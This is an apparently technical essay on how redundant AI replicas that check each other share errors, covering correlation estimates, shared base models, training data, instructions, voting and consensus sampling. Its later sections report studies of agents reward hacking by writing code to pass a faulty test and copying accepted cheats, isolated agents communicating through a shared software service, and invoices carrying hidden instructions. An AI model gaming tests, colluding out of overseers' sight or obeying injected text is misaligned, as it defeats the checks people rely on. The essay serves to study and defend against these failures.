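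Joint errors are rare, so an estimate of their rate should come with a confidence interval. Chen uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact even for small counts. For 17 failures in 330 problems, the estimated rate is 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. If the true rate were 3.0 percent, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 17 or more failures. If it were 8.1 percent, there would be the same chance of 17 or fewer.

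The company would need many more invoices than that. In a sample of 500, it might find three joint errors. It would then estimate 60 a day, with an interval from about 12 to 174. Even if it found none, the true figure could be as high as 74 a day.

Reviewing the disagreements would show which model is wrong more often, but the reviewers would never see the 63 invoices on which both are wrong. The company could instead check a random sample of the invoices on which the models agree. If it checked 100 of these every day for 30 days, it would expect to find about 19 joint errors. That would put the daily total between about 37 and 96, which is precise enough for many decisions. The checks would also show whether the figure was rising.

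Even a careful sample will miss some errors, because a forged invoice that gets past both models may also fool the person labeling it. The company should therefore correct the labels when a supplier later complains or a fraud comes to light. The result also depends on the mix of invoices. If the number of hard invoices doubled from 400 to 800 a day, joint errors would double too, even though neither model had changed. A fraudster who found a forgery that passed both models could cause such a shift deliberately.

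Random checks are good for estimating the rate of joint errors but inefficient for finding them. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. In the lowest 10 percent, about 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of all the accepted claims. Ranking claims this way requires access to the models' activations and labeled examples to train the probes. The company should keep checks chosen by this ranking separate from the random ones, because including them would inflate the estimated rate of joint errors.

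### Finding contradictions without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also developed a check that works when nobody knows the correct answer. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". The operator asks each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and the operator can count a shared error without knowing which claim is false.

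The invoice company could ask each model whether "the account number on this invoice matches the supplier's record" and, in a separate request, whether "the account number on this invoice differs from the supplier's record". One of these statements must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they agree on a false answer. The share of invoices on which this happens is a minimum for their rate of false agreement on this question.

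The true figure may be much higher, because two models can share an error without contradicting themselves. Suppose they judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those, both models also accept the true claim, so the check counts six shared errors. The check misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim and is therefore consistent, though wrong. Without labels, a pair on which both models are consistently wrong looks the same as one on which both are right.

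In tests on four of the datasets, the check found 71 to 98 percent of the false agreement between the models' yes-or-no outputs. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to say yes to almost anything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the check found 30 to 78 percent. It found even less with some of the probes, which seldom contradicted themselves because they were trained on both claims of each pair.

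A count near zero may therefore mean only that the models are consistent. The check also requires that exactly one statement in each pair be true. If an invoice shows no account number, both of the company's statements could be false, and if a badly worded pair has two true statements, the check would count errors that never happened. If a forged supplier record leads both models to treat a fraudster's account as the right one, each will accept the first statement and reject the second, and the check will miss the error.

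## Finding and removing the causes that replicas share

Measuring error correlation shows that two replicas fail together, but to reduce the correlation, an operator has to find out what they have in common. In the Tandem Computers journal, for example, Norwood called the Integrity S2's Unix kernel a single point of failure, since a bug in it would stop all three processors. Gray had made the same point about programs that run in lock-step on separate processors, where both copies execute any bug together and fail in the same way.

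For the best protection, Gray suggested keeping a second copy of important data at a distant site, with different administrators, hardware and environment but the same software. He estimated that this would protect against the 75 percent of failures in his records that software had not caused. It would also guard against most software faults, because these usually depended on rare circumstances that would not occur at both sites at once.

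### The backup that failed first

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

Both units ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running because the software came from Ariane 4, where the routine had to continue for a while in case of a late hold in the countdown. One of the values it calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store in the 16 bits it used for the result. The software treated this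 as a failure and shut the unit down.

The backup shut down first. The active unit followed within one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data. As a result, the flight computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

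Shutting down after an error is fail-fast behavior, which works well when the fault is in one unit. Here both units were working properly, and the fault was in the design they shared. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four but not the other three, which included the one that caused the failure, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed those three could not grow too large.

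Comparing the two units would not have helped, since both made the same calculation and stopped for the same reason. A ground test of one unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. Similarly, a company that starts to receive a new kind of invoice should test its models on labeled examples of it, because a second model may handle these invoices as badly as the first.

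The company can also investigate the joint errors that its random checks have found by changing one shared part at a time and rerunning the same invoices. If both models decide correctly after someone rewrites their instructions, the old instructions were probably at fault. Each version needs several runs, since the models' random sampling can also change a decision.

### Common weights and base models

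Two products with different names may run on the same weights or be adapted from the same base model. Adapted models keep much of what the base model learned, including its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Llama model that handles images and a text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. The paper attributes this to Meta having built the image model on a closely related text model.

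They also estimated how much each shared trait adds to agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8, compared with average agreement of 42 percent across all pairs. On the Helm leaderboard, a shared developer added only about 2 points. The traits they measured, including accuracy and size, explained about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face. An operator should therefore ask each supplier which base model its product uses, then compare the models' wrong answers on a labeled sample. If the wrong answers are nearly identical, the second model is a poor check on the first, even if the supplier says the two are unrelated.

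A newer model from the same developer can still find some of the older one's errors. After Anthropic traced a fault in Claude Code to one change in the program, it asked two of its models to review that change. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, but it is a reason to test a pair of models before rejecting it.

### Overlapping training data

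Models with separate weights may have learned from the same web pages and books. If a popular page gives a wrong date, several models can learn it. The evidence that shared training data causes shared errors is mostly indirect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. Common training data could explain this, but so could faulty questions. On one question, all four models in the study chose D, while the answer key gave B. The sample was very small, and in one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, the overlap was not statistically significant.

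A hoax shows more clearly how one source can mislead several models. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and wrote fake papers about it, with references to "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons" as clues. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all treated the disease as real. Asking a second or third chatbot would have seemed to confirm it, though asking the same one again might have worked better. When the journal Nature later ran tests, ChatGPT first described the disease as probably made up, then a few days later as real, Futurism reported.

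A chatbot can absorb such papers in training or find them in a live search. Either way, adding more models won't help if they all rely on the same papers. Gorbett and colleagues cite Afrin and Shihab (2026), who found that averaging does not remove an error common to all evaluators, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores. The remedy is to check against something outside the models' training data. For an invoice, that could be the signed contract, or a call to the supplier at a phone number the company already had.

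### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's mistakes directly from the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can also acquire traits that aren't mentioned in the text, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything but numbers. The researchers train a student model on the rest, and the student then sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in several OpenAI models and one Qwen model.

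Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights, and their theory gave a reason to expect this. Later studies disagree about how far the effect extends. If it were strong between different models, two replicas trained on the same teacher's outputs could share a bias that nobody would find by inspecting the training text.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the prompt began with the same introduction as in training, but in only 13 percent without it. The rate before training was about 9 percent.

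Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14 percent did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

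Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained. A filter that removes words can't remove this kind of signal.

By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle and leaves closed frontier models to future work. Hidden signals in numbers are therefore probably a minor cause of errors shared by replicas from different families. Ordinary prose may carry such signals better, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text.

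The larger danger is that one model learns the other's mistakes. Suppose the invoice company trains its second model on a year of the first model's decisions because it has no other examples. The second model will learn the first one's errors as correct answers, so the two will agree on them. The company should train on decisions that people have checked, and ask its suppliers whether either model learned from the other's outputs.

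### The same instructions

The April 2026 instruction telling Claude Code to keep its messages short affected three models at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. After the release, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, which revealed the damage. Anthropic now tests every change to this prompt on each model separately and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

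An operator with two replicas can also give new instructions to only one of them at first. If mismatches then rise from 274 a day to 400, the new instructions have altered decisions, and a person can check whether the new decisions are better. If both replicas receive the instructions at once, they may start making the same new mistake, and the number of mismatches may hardly change.

This doesn't help if the instructions were wrong from the start. To guard against that, two people can write the instructions separately, each working from the company's signed policy. The payment software should also enforce simple limits itself, such as the largest amount it may pay without a person's approval.

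### The same documents

Two replicas that process the same forged invoice can both pay it. An instruction hidden in the invoice may also work on several models, including some its author never tested.

The company can reduce this risk by giving the replicas different evidence. One replica processes the invoice and proposes a payment. The other receives only the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's stored bank details, and works out what the company owes. The comparator then checks the proposed payment against the expected one. Text hidden in the invoice never reaches the second replica, so it can't influence both.

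The two sources must be separate. If a fraudster has persuaded someone to change the stored bank details, both replicas will produce the fraudster's account number. The company therefore has to verify any change to those details before either replica can use them.

### The same software

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn too, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

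A company that used those two models in Claude Code to check each other would have had the same bug in both replicas. It could have avoided this by running the second model in different software, or at least by updating the replicas a week or two apart, so that it could check the new version against the old one in the meantime.

This advice conflicts with exact comparison, which requires identical software. A company that also wants to detect faulty chips could run a small sample of invoices through an identical copy on another machine.

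### The same comparator and the same operator

A company with a single comparator lacks the protection of the S2's duplicate voters. If a bug makes the comparator report a match every time, the system will appear to be running without errors. The company can detect such a bug by giving the comparator a few pairs of mismatched records every day and checking that each pair raises an alarm.

The comparator also has to detect when a replica has given no answer. If the supplier database is down, both replicas may return the same error message, which a simple comparison would count as a match. Something similar happened on Ariane 5, whose flight computer treated diagnostic data as measurements.

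People can be a common cause too. Administration was Gray's largest category of failures. An administrator who can change both replicas can break both with one wrong command. The company can give control of the two replicas to different people, as at Gray's distant site. A smaller company can require a second person to approve changes and forbid changing both replicas on the same day.

### When one replica copies another

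Two replicas can differ in all these respects and still make the same mistake because one has seen the other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

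Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, its agents cheated in 7 percent of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, even if it cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

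These figures suggest how much contact between agents could weaken a comparison of their outputs. If two agents each cheated on 7 percent of tasks independently, both would cheat on about 0.5 percent (0.07²). If the second agent always saw the first one's accepted work and cheated on 94 percent of the tasks where the first had cheated, both would cheat on about 6.6 percent. The true difference would probably be smaller, since every agent is more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. Looking for duplicated text would not have exposed the copying, because the agents that cheated after seeing an example wrote their own code.

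Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and demonstrates a method that works. Permission alone had a large effect. When agents with no examples were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that weren't told this.

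Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks without warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

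These rates may not apply to invoice agents, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The evidence that contact caused the copying is stronger, because Vaid kept the model and the rule against cheating the same and changed only what the agents could see.

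### What shared-nothing would mean for AI replicas

To apply the shared-nothing principle to AI replicas that check each other, the operator would have to separate several things.

Each replica should start every task with its own fresh context, the text the model processes. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent received only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the comparison group's, but notes can still carry other errors from one model to another.

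Each replica also needs its own long-term memory. If both save notes in the same supplier file, the second may read the first one's conclusion before reaching its own. The operator should keep comparison results out of both memories, since a replica with a record of past mismatches could adjust its answers to match the other's.

Tools are harder to separate, because a tool that isn't meant for communication may still allow it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a shared service for installing software. Separate accounts therefore don't isolate two replicas if both can write to the same folder, cache or log. The operator can test the separation by putting a made-up reference number in one replica's context and searching the other's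 inputs and files for it.

Finally, neither replica should see the other's answer before committing to its own. Each sends its payment record to a store that only the comparator can read, and the store locks the record when it arrives. The comparator opens the records only after both have arrived. If the company later has the models discuss a mismatch, it should keep the original records, because agreement reached in discussion is much weaker evidence than agreement reached separately.

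### What separation costs

Each form of separation has a price, so a company may decide to keep some causes in common.

| What the operator separates | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Base model and developer | The second model may be less accurate |
| Training examples | People have to check the examples |
| Instructions | Two authors may interpret the policy differently in borderline cases |
| Documents | The sources may conflict for harmless reasons |
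| Software | Exact comparison no longer works |
| Administrators | More staff and slower changes |
| Contact between replicas | Neither can warn the other about a problem |

Isolated replicas can't warn each other, which matters because warnings reduced cheating in some of Vaid's experiments. In teams with one cheater and no "accepted" labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The replicas can instead send their warnings to the operator, who can pause the task or correct it for both.

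The second model's accuracy can matter more than its independence. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse checker may make errors that are less correlated with the first model's, but make more of them. If the invoice company halved the error correlation but tripled the second model's error rate to 6 percent, the number of joint errors would stay about the same. At 10 percent, joint errors would rise from about 63 to 83 a day, and disagreements from 274 to 1,034.

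Separate documents can also cause many false alarms. An invoice may differ from the purchase order because the supplier added a delivery charge or sent only part of the goods. If this happened on 3 percent of the company's 10,000 daily invoices, it would cause about 300 extra mismatches, more than the disagreements between the two models. The company could set the comparator to ignore differences of up to 50 dollars, but a fraudster who discovered the rule could add 49 dollars to every bill. The company would be safer allowing small differences only in the amount and none in the account number, since a wrong account number sends the whole payment to the wrong person.

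## Responding when replicas disagree

Two invoice models with an error correlation of 0.3 disagree about 274 times a day. Each time, the company can stop the payment, ask a person to decide, run the models again, trust one model over the other, or add a third model and take a vote. HP's engineers faced similar choices in their 2005 NonStop design and settled them with fixed rules.

### The 2005 NonStop rules

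The response to a disagreement depended on whether each NonStop processor contained two or three microprocessors. With two, a few faults, such as an error on one microprocessor's bus, revealed which one had failed, and the other carried on alone. But if the voter detected only an unexplained mismatch, the whole NonStop processor halted, and backups elsewhere took over its work.

With three microprocessors, the voter sent the output that two of them agreed on, and software shut down the third. If all three differed, the NonStop processor halted. Bernick and colleagues knew of no single fault that could cause a three-way mismatch.

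HP also offered an optional rule for breaking a tie between two microprocessors. The hardware kept a "probation" bit for each microprocessor. The system set this bit for a short time after restarting a microprocessor with a known error, or when a microprocessor had needed an unusual number of automatic corrections. If an unexplained mismatch occurred while one microprocessor was on probation, the voter accepted the other's output. The rule was based on the assumption that a microprocessor with recent problems was likely to have more.

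When a microprocessor lost a vote because of a single error, the system could treat the fault as temporary and restart it, then copy a working microprocessor's memory into it while customers' programs kept running. Copying 32 gigabytes took less than ten minutes, and the programs paused for only a few milliseconds at the end. If the error came back, the hardware needed replacing.

When software failed, the system could also leave one microprocessor's memory untouched for engineers to study while restarting the others immediately. Similarly, the invoice company should save both payment records, the prompts, the random seeds and the model versions before it tries to resolve a mismatch.

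### Which rules need rare, independent faults

Halting a model after every unexplained mismatch is practical only if mismatches are rare. At 274 a day, or about one every five minutes, the company can't shut down a model each time. It can instead stop processing the affected invoice and let both models continue with the rest.

The two-against-one rule depends on replicas failing independently. If each of three microprocessors independently failed on one operation in a million, a given pair would fail together on about one in a trillion. When one differed from the other two, it would almost certainly be the faulty one. Language models often share errors, so the model that disagrees with the other two may be the only one that is right.

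The probation rule assumes that a faulty unit stays faulty. That is often true of a chip, but a model that misjudged a handwritten invoice is not especially likely to misjudge a typed one later. A similar rule could still be useful after an update. For the first few days, the company could use the unchanged model's decision whenever the updated model disagreed with it.

Reloading the weights from a verified file will fix a server whose copy is corrupted, but it won't fix an error learned in training, because the file contains that error too.

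HP's rules work much better for two copies of one model with repeatable arithmetic, because healthy copies then almost never produce different outputs. After a mismatch, the company can take both machines out of service, run the saved invoice on a third, and reload or replace the machine whose tokens differ from the third's.

### Running the models again or trusting one of them

Running the models again helps if the disagreement came from chance. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of deciding correctly on an invoice. Taking the majority of five samples reduces the chance of error from 10 percent to less than 1 percent. But if the model has learned something false and has a 90 percent chance of deciding wrongly, majority voting raises the chance of error to more than 99 percent.

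The company should fix the number of reruns in advance rather than rerun the task until the models agree. Suppose one model decides to pay a forged invoice 90 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. On each run, both choose "pay" 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and both choose "hold" 8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8). If the company reran them until they matched, it would pay the forger 69 percent of the time (0.18 / 0.26).

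The company could instead send disputed cases to a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every case. Chen tested a related arrangement in which a cheap model, GPT-5-nano, answered each question five times. If its answers varied too much, the system sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8. The cheap model was right on about 75 percent of the questions and the expensive one on 92 percent. Choosing which questions to send this way was 11 percentage points more accurate than choosing them at random, at the same cost.

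Always trusting the same model is simple, but then the second model's answers change nothing. Choosing which model to trust on each question is harder. Chen tested four programs that made this choice from a pool of 15 models, where perfect choices would have beaten the best single model by about 4 points. A simple text classifier scored 90.6 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for the best model, a difference that could easily be chance. Two more elaborate classifiers did worse than the best model. The fourth program, the language model GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

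All four programs worked from the question alone, before seeing any answers. A judge that can compare two payment records with the invoice has more information and might do better.

### Majority or unanimity with three models

Suppose the company adds a third model that is as accurate as the other two. Each model is wrong on 2 percent of the 10,000 daily invoices, and any given pair is wrong together on 0.628 percent, or about 63 invoices. The only possible decisions are "pay" and "hold", so a majority vote is wrong whenever at least two models are wrong.

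Adding the joint error rates of the three pairs counts an invoice once if exactly two models are wrong, but three times if all three are. With β for the all-wrong rate, the correct total is:

P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.00628 − 2β

The figures for the pairs do not determine β. It could be as low as zero, and it can't exceed 0.00628 because all three models can't be wrong together more often than any two of them are. The majority is wrong on 188 invoices a day if β is zero (3 × 62.8) and on 63 if β is 0.00628 (188.4 − 2 × 62.8).

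If the company acts only when all three models agree, a wrong decision gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens between 0 and 63 times a day. A person has to decide every invoice on which the models disagree. The chance that at least one model is wrong is 3 × 0.02 − 3 × 0.00628 + β. Subtracting β, the chance that all three are wrong, leaves 0.04116, or about 412 invoices a day for a person to decide.

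| Rule | Wrong decisions let through each day | Invoices sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 200 | 0 |
| Two models, with a person deciding disagreements | 63 | 274 |
| Three models, majority vote | 63 to 188 | 0 |
| Three models, unanimity required | 0 to 63 | 412 |

The table assumes that the person always decides correctly. It also leaves out the invoices that the models agree to hold, which a person checks anyway.

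With three models, a majority vote and a unanimity rule work best under opposite conditions. If the models' joint errors fall on different invoices, a majority vote lets many of them through, while a unanimity rule exposes them. If the same forgeries fool all three models, the third model adds almost nothing to a unanimity rule. The two companies described earlier had models with almost the same error rates and correlations, but their results would differ. At the company with 400 hard invoices, a majority vote would let through about 141 wrong decisions and a unanimity rule 26. At the company with 62 perfect forgeries, the figures would be 68 and 62, so the unanimity rule would require about 408 daily reviews to prevent only six more errors than a majority vote.

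Voting on whole payment records works differently, because two models can be wrong in different ways. Suppose β is zero and two wrong models produce the same wrong record 60 percent of the time. About 113 of the 188 majority errors would still get through, and the other 75 would become three-way mismatches. Under HP's rule the system would halt, which here means holding the invoice for a person to check. The invoice company would see such mismatches routinely, although HP's engineers knew of no single fault that could cause one.

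### A vote on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues reported a test in which a majority vote did worse than the best single model. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without access to documents or the web. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, which is about 19 fewer correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored higher than the vote.

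At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. The paper attributes this to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

They conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. The test doesn't fully support such a broad conclusion, because the models were so unequal. The weakest scored 0.577, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. A vote among the four best models might have done better. The vote of all 15 also beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, by almost 10 points, so voting would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. A company that has tested its models on labeled invoices should compare any proposed vote with its best model alone.

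A unanimity rule would have left lawyers to answer about two-thirds of the questions themselves. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, while on the other 205 some were right and some wrong. At least 95 percent of the unanimous answers were therefore correct, compared with 90.5 percent of Gemini's answers to the whole set, but the unanimous questions were probably easier.

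### Consensus sampling

Voting works only if answers can match. Two models asked to write the same program will almost never produce the same text, and a person who inspects the programs may miss a security hole that one model planted. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for such cases that compares the probabilities several models give to one output.

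The operator chooses two numbers. One is s, how many of the k models the operator assumes are safe, without having to know which ones. The other is R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt works as follows:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random and has it generate an output.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given to that output.
3. It averages the s smallest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all k.
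4. It releases the output with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, it discards the output and starts again.

If the software has released nothing after R attempts, it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and the operator assumes that two are safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two smallest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02. The ratio of these averages is 0.75, so the software releases the output 75 percent of the time. Now suppose an unsafe model proposes a program with a hidden flaw and gives it a probability of 0.3, while the other two models each give it 0.0001. The ratio is about 0.001, so the software discards the program about 999 times out of 1,000.

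The method has a mathematical guarantee that covers any set of harmful outputs, even if nobody has defined "harmful" in advance. The chance of releasing one of these outputs is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of releasing one within ten attempts is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

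The proof starts with a single attempt, where the chance of generating a given output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying that by the ratio in step 3 gives the average of the s smallest. This can't be larger than the average for the s safe models, because the s smallest probabilities have the lowest average of any s. With R attempts, the chance is at most R times as large. More attempts therefore add risk, as they did when the company reran two models until they agreed, but here the operator has set a limit on that risk.

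The guarantee covers safety but doesn't ensure that the software gives an answer. To limit how often it abstains, Kalai and colleagues require that more than half of the models be safe and overlap enough, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. In their example, two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of abstaining after R attempts is then at most 0.9^R, or about 35 percent after 10 and 12 percent after 20.

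The main practical difficulty is that ordinary language models can have very little overlap, and it may shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The software would then abstain on nearly every long answer, even if every model were safe. The method also needs every model's probability for a finished output, which not every provider makes available.

The researchers tested the method on 30 prompts, using two ordinary image sources and one that hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and it abstained on 37 percent of prompts when allowed one attempt but on none when allowed four. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third assigned a probability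 of one to its own image. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could have been as high as 12 percent.

Short decisions don't have this overlap problem, but the method behaves much like a vote when applied to them. Suppose a forgery fools one of three invoice models, which chooses "pay" with a probability of 0.9, while the other two choose it with a probability of 0.05. With s set to 2, about 9 percent of the answers the software releases will be "pay". If two models are fooled, 83 percent will be. Setting s to 1 is closer to requiring unanimity, and with one fooled model the software would discard 85 percent of its attempts.

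The guarantee therefore offers little protection against errors that most of the models learned in training, because those models are not safe on the affected invoices. It works better against a flaw in one model, such as a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models to defeat the method. Kalai and colleagues expect less benefit against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models.

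### Comparison in products and cars

Microsoft's Researcher agent, which writes reports from web pages and a company's own files, has a mode called Council that shows users where two models differ. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. A third model, acting as judge, then summarizes where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. It compares the reports' meaning, and a disagreement does not halt the process. According to Microsoft's help page, Council is an early-access feature, and users keep both reports and can choose one or combine them.

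This suits research, where a disagreement may be the most useful thing in the reports. But the user then has two long documents to check, and someone who reads only the summary depends on the judge to have identified every important difference.

In Researcher's default mode, Critique, one model writes a draft and a second reviews and improves it, so the user receives a single report. Because the second model has seen the draft, its approval does not count as a separate answer. In Microsoft's tests on 100 research tasks, Critique scored higher than a single model by 2.58 points for factual accuracy and 3.33 for breadth and depth. The blog post gives no scores for Council.

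Cars with automated driving have duplicate computers because a car at highway speed can't simply halt its computer, whereas a payment can wait for a person. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* describes the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019, in which two chips receive the same sensor data and each computes a plan for the car. A safety system then compares the plans, and the car acts once they agree. The processor that compares them has two cores in lock-step, much like the paired chips in a NonStop CLX. WikiChip does not explain what the car does if the plans differ. If both chips run the same neural networks, the comparison can reveal a faulty chip but not a mistake that the networks learned in training.

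Tesla's current practice is less clear. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus* repeats the company's claim that the two halves of its newer computer run the same tasks and check each other's results. The electric-car news site Electrek reports that Tesla now uses the full capacity of both chips, which makes it less likely that the system has enough redundancy for driverless operation. Neither source is a technical document, and the cars may no longer follow the 2019 design.

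Waymo compares the onboard computer in its driverless taxis to two independent engines. According to its *A look under our trunk* (2026), the two halves normally work as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo doesn't describe comparing their outputs, so the arrangement as described is closer to a NonStop process pair than to the Integrity S2.

### The reviewer's workload

If checking an invoice takes five minutes, 412 reviews take about 34 hours, or a day's work for five people. Reviewing the disagreements between two models would take about 23 hours. Both figures are small compared with the 833 hours needed to check all 10,000 invoices, but the review work would be permanent.

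Reviewers make mistakes too, so they improve on a majority vote only if the majority is wrong about disputed invoices more often than they are. At the company with 400 hard invoices, the majority would be wrong on 115 of the 408 disputed ones, or 28 percent, while reviewers with a 5 percent error rate would be wrong on only about 20. At the company with perfect forgeries, the majority would be wrong on only six disputed invoices, so the same reviewers would make more errors than the majority. A company can tell which case applies by recording how often its reviewers overrule the majority and having a second person check a sample of those decisions. It should measure reviewers' errors on disputed invoices specifically, since these are probably harder than average for people too.

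If the majority is usually right, reviewers who can see the vote may start approving the majority's choice without looking closely. The company can avoid this by showing reviewers the invoice and supporting documents, and revealing the models' decisions only after they have recorded their own. This takes longer than choosing between two answers, but it keeps the reviewer's judgment separate from the models'.

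Under a unanimity rule, adding models increases the workload. At the company with 400 hard invoices, two models would disagree on about 272 invoices a day, three on 408 and ten on 790. Adding the third model would prevent 38 errors a day and require 136 more reviews. Adding another seven would prevent about 26 more errors and require 382 more reviews.

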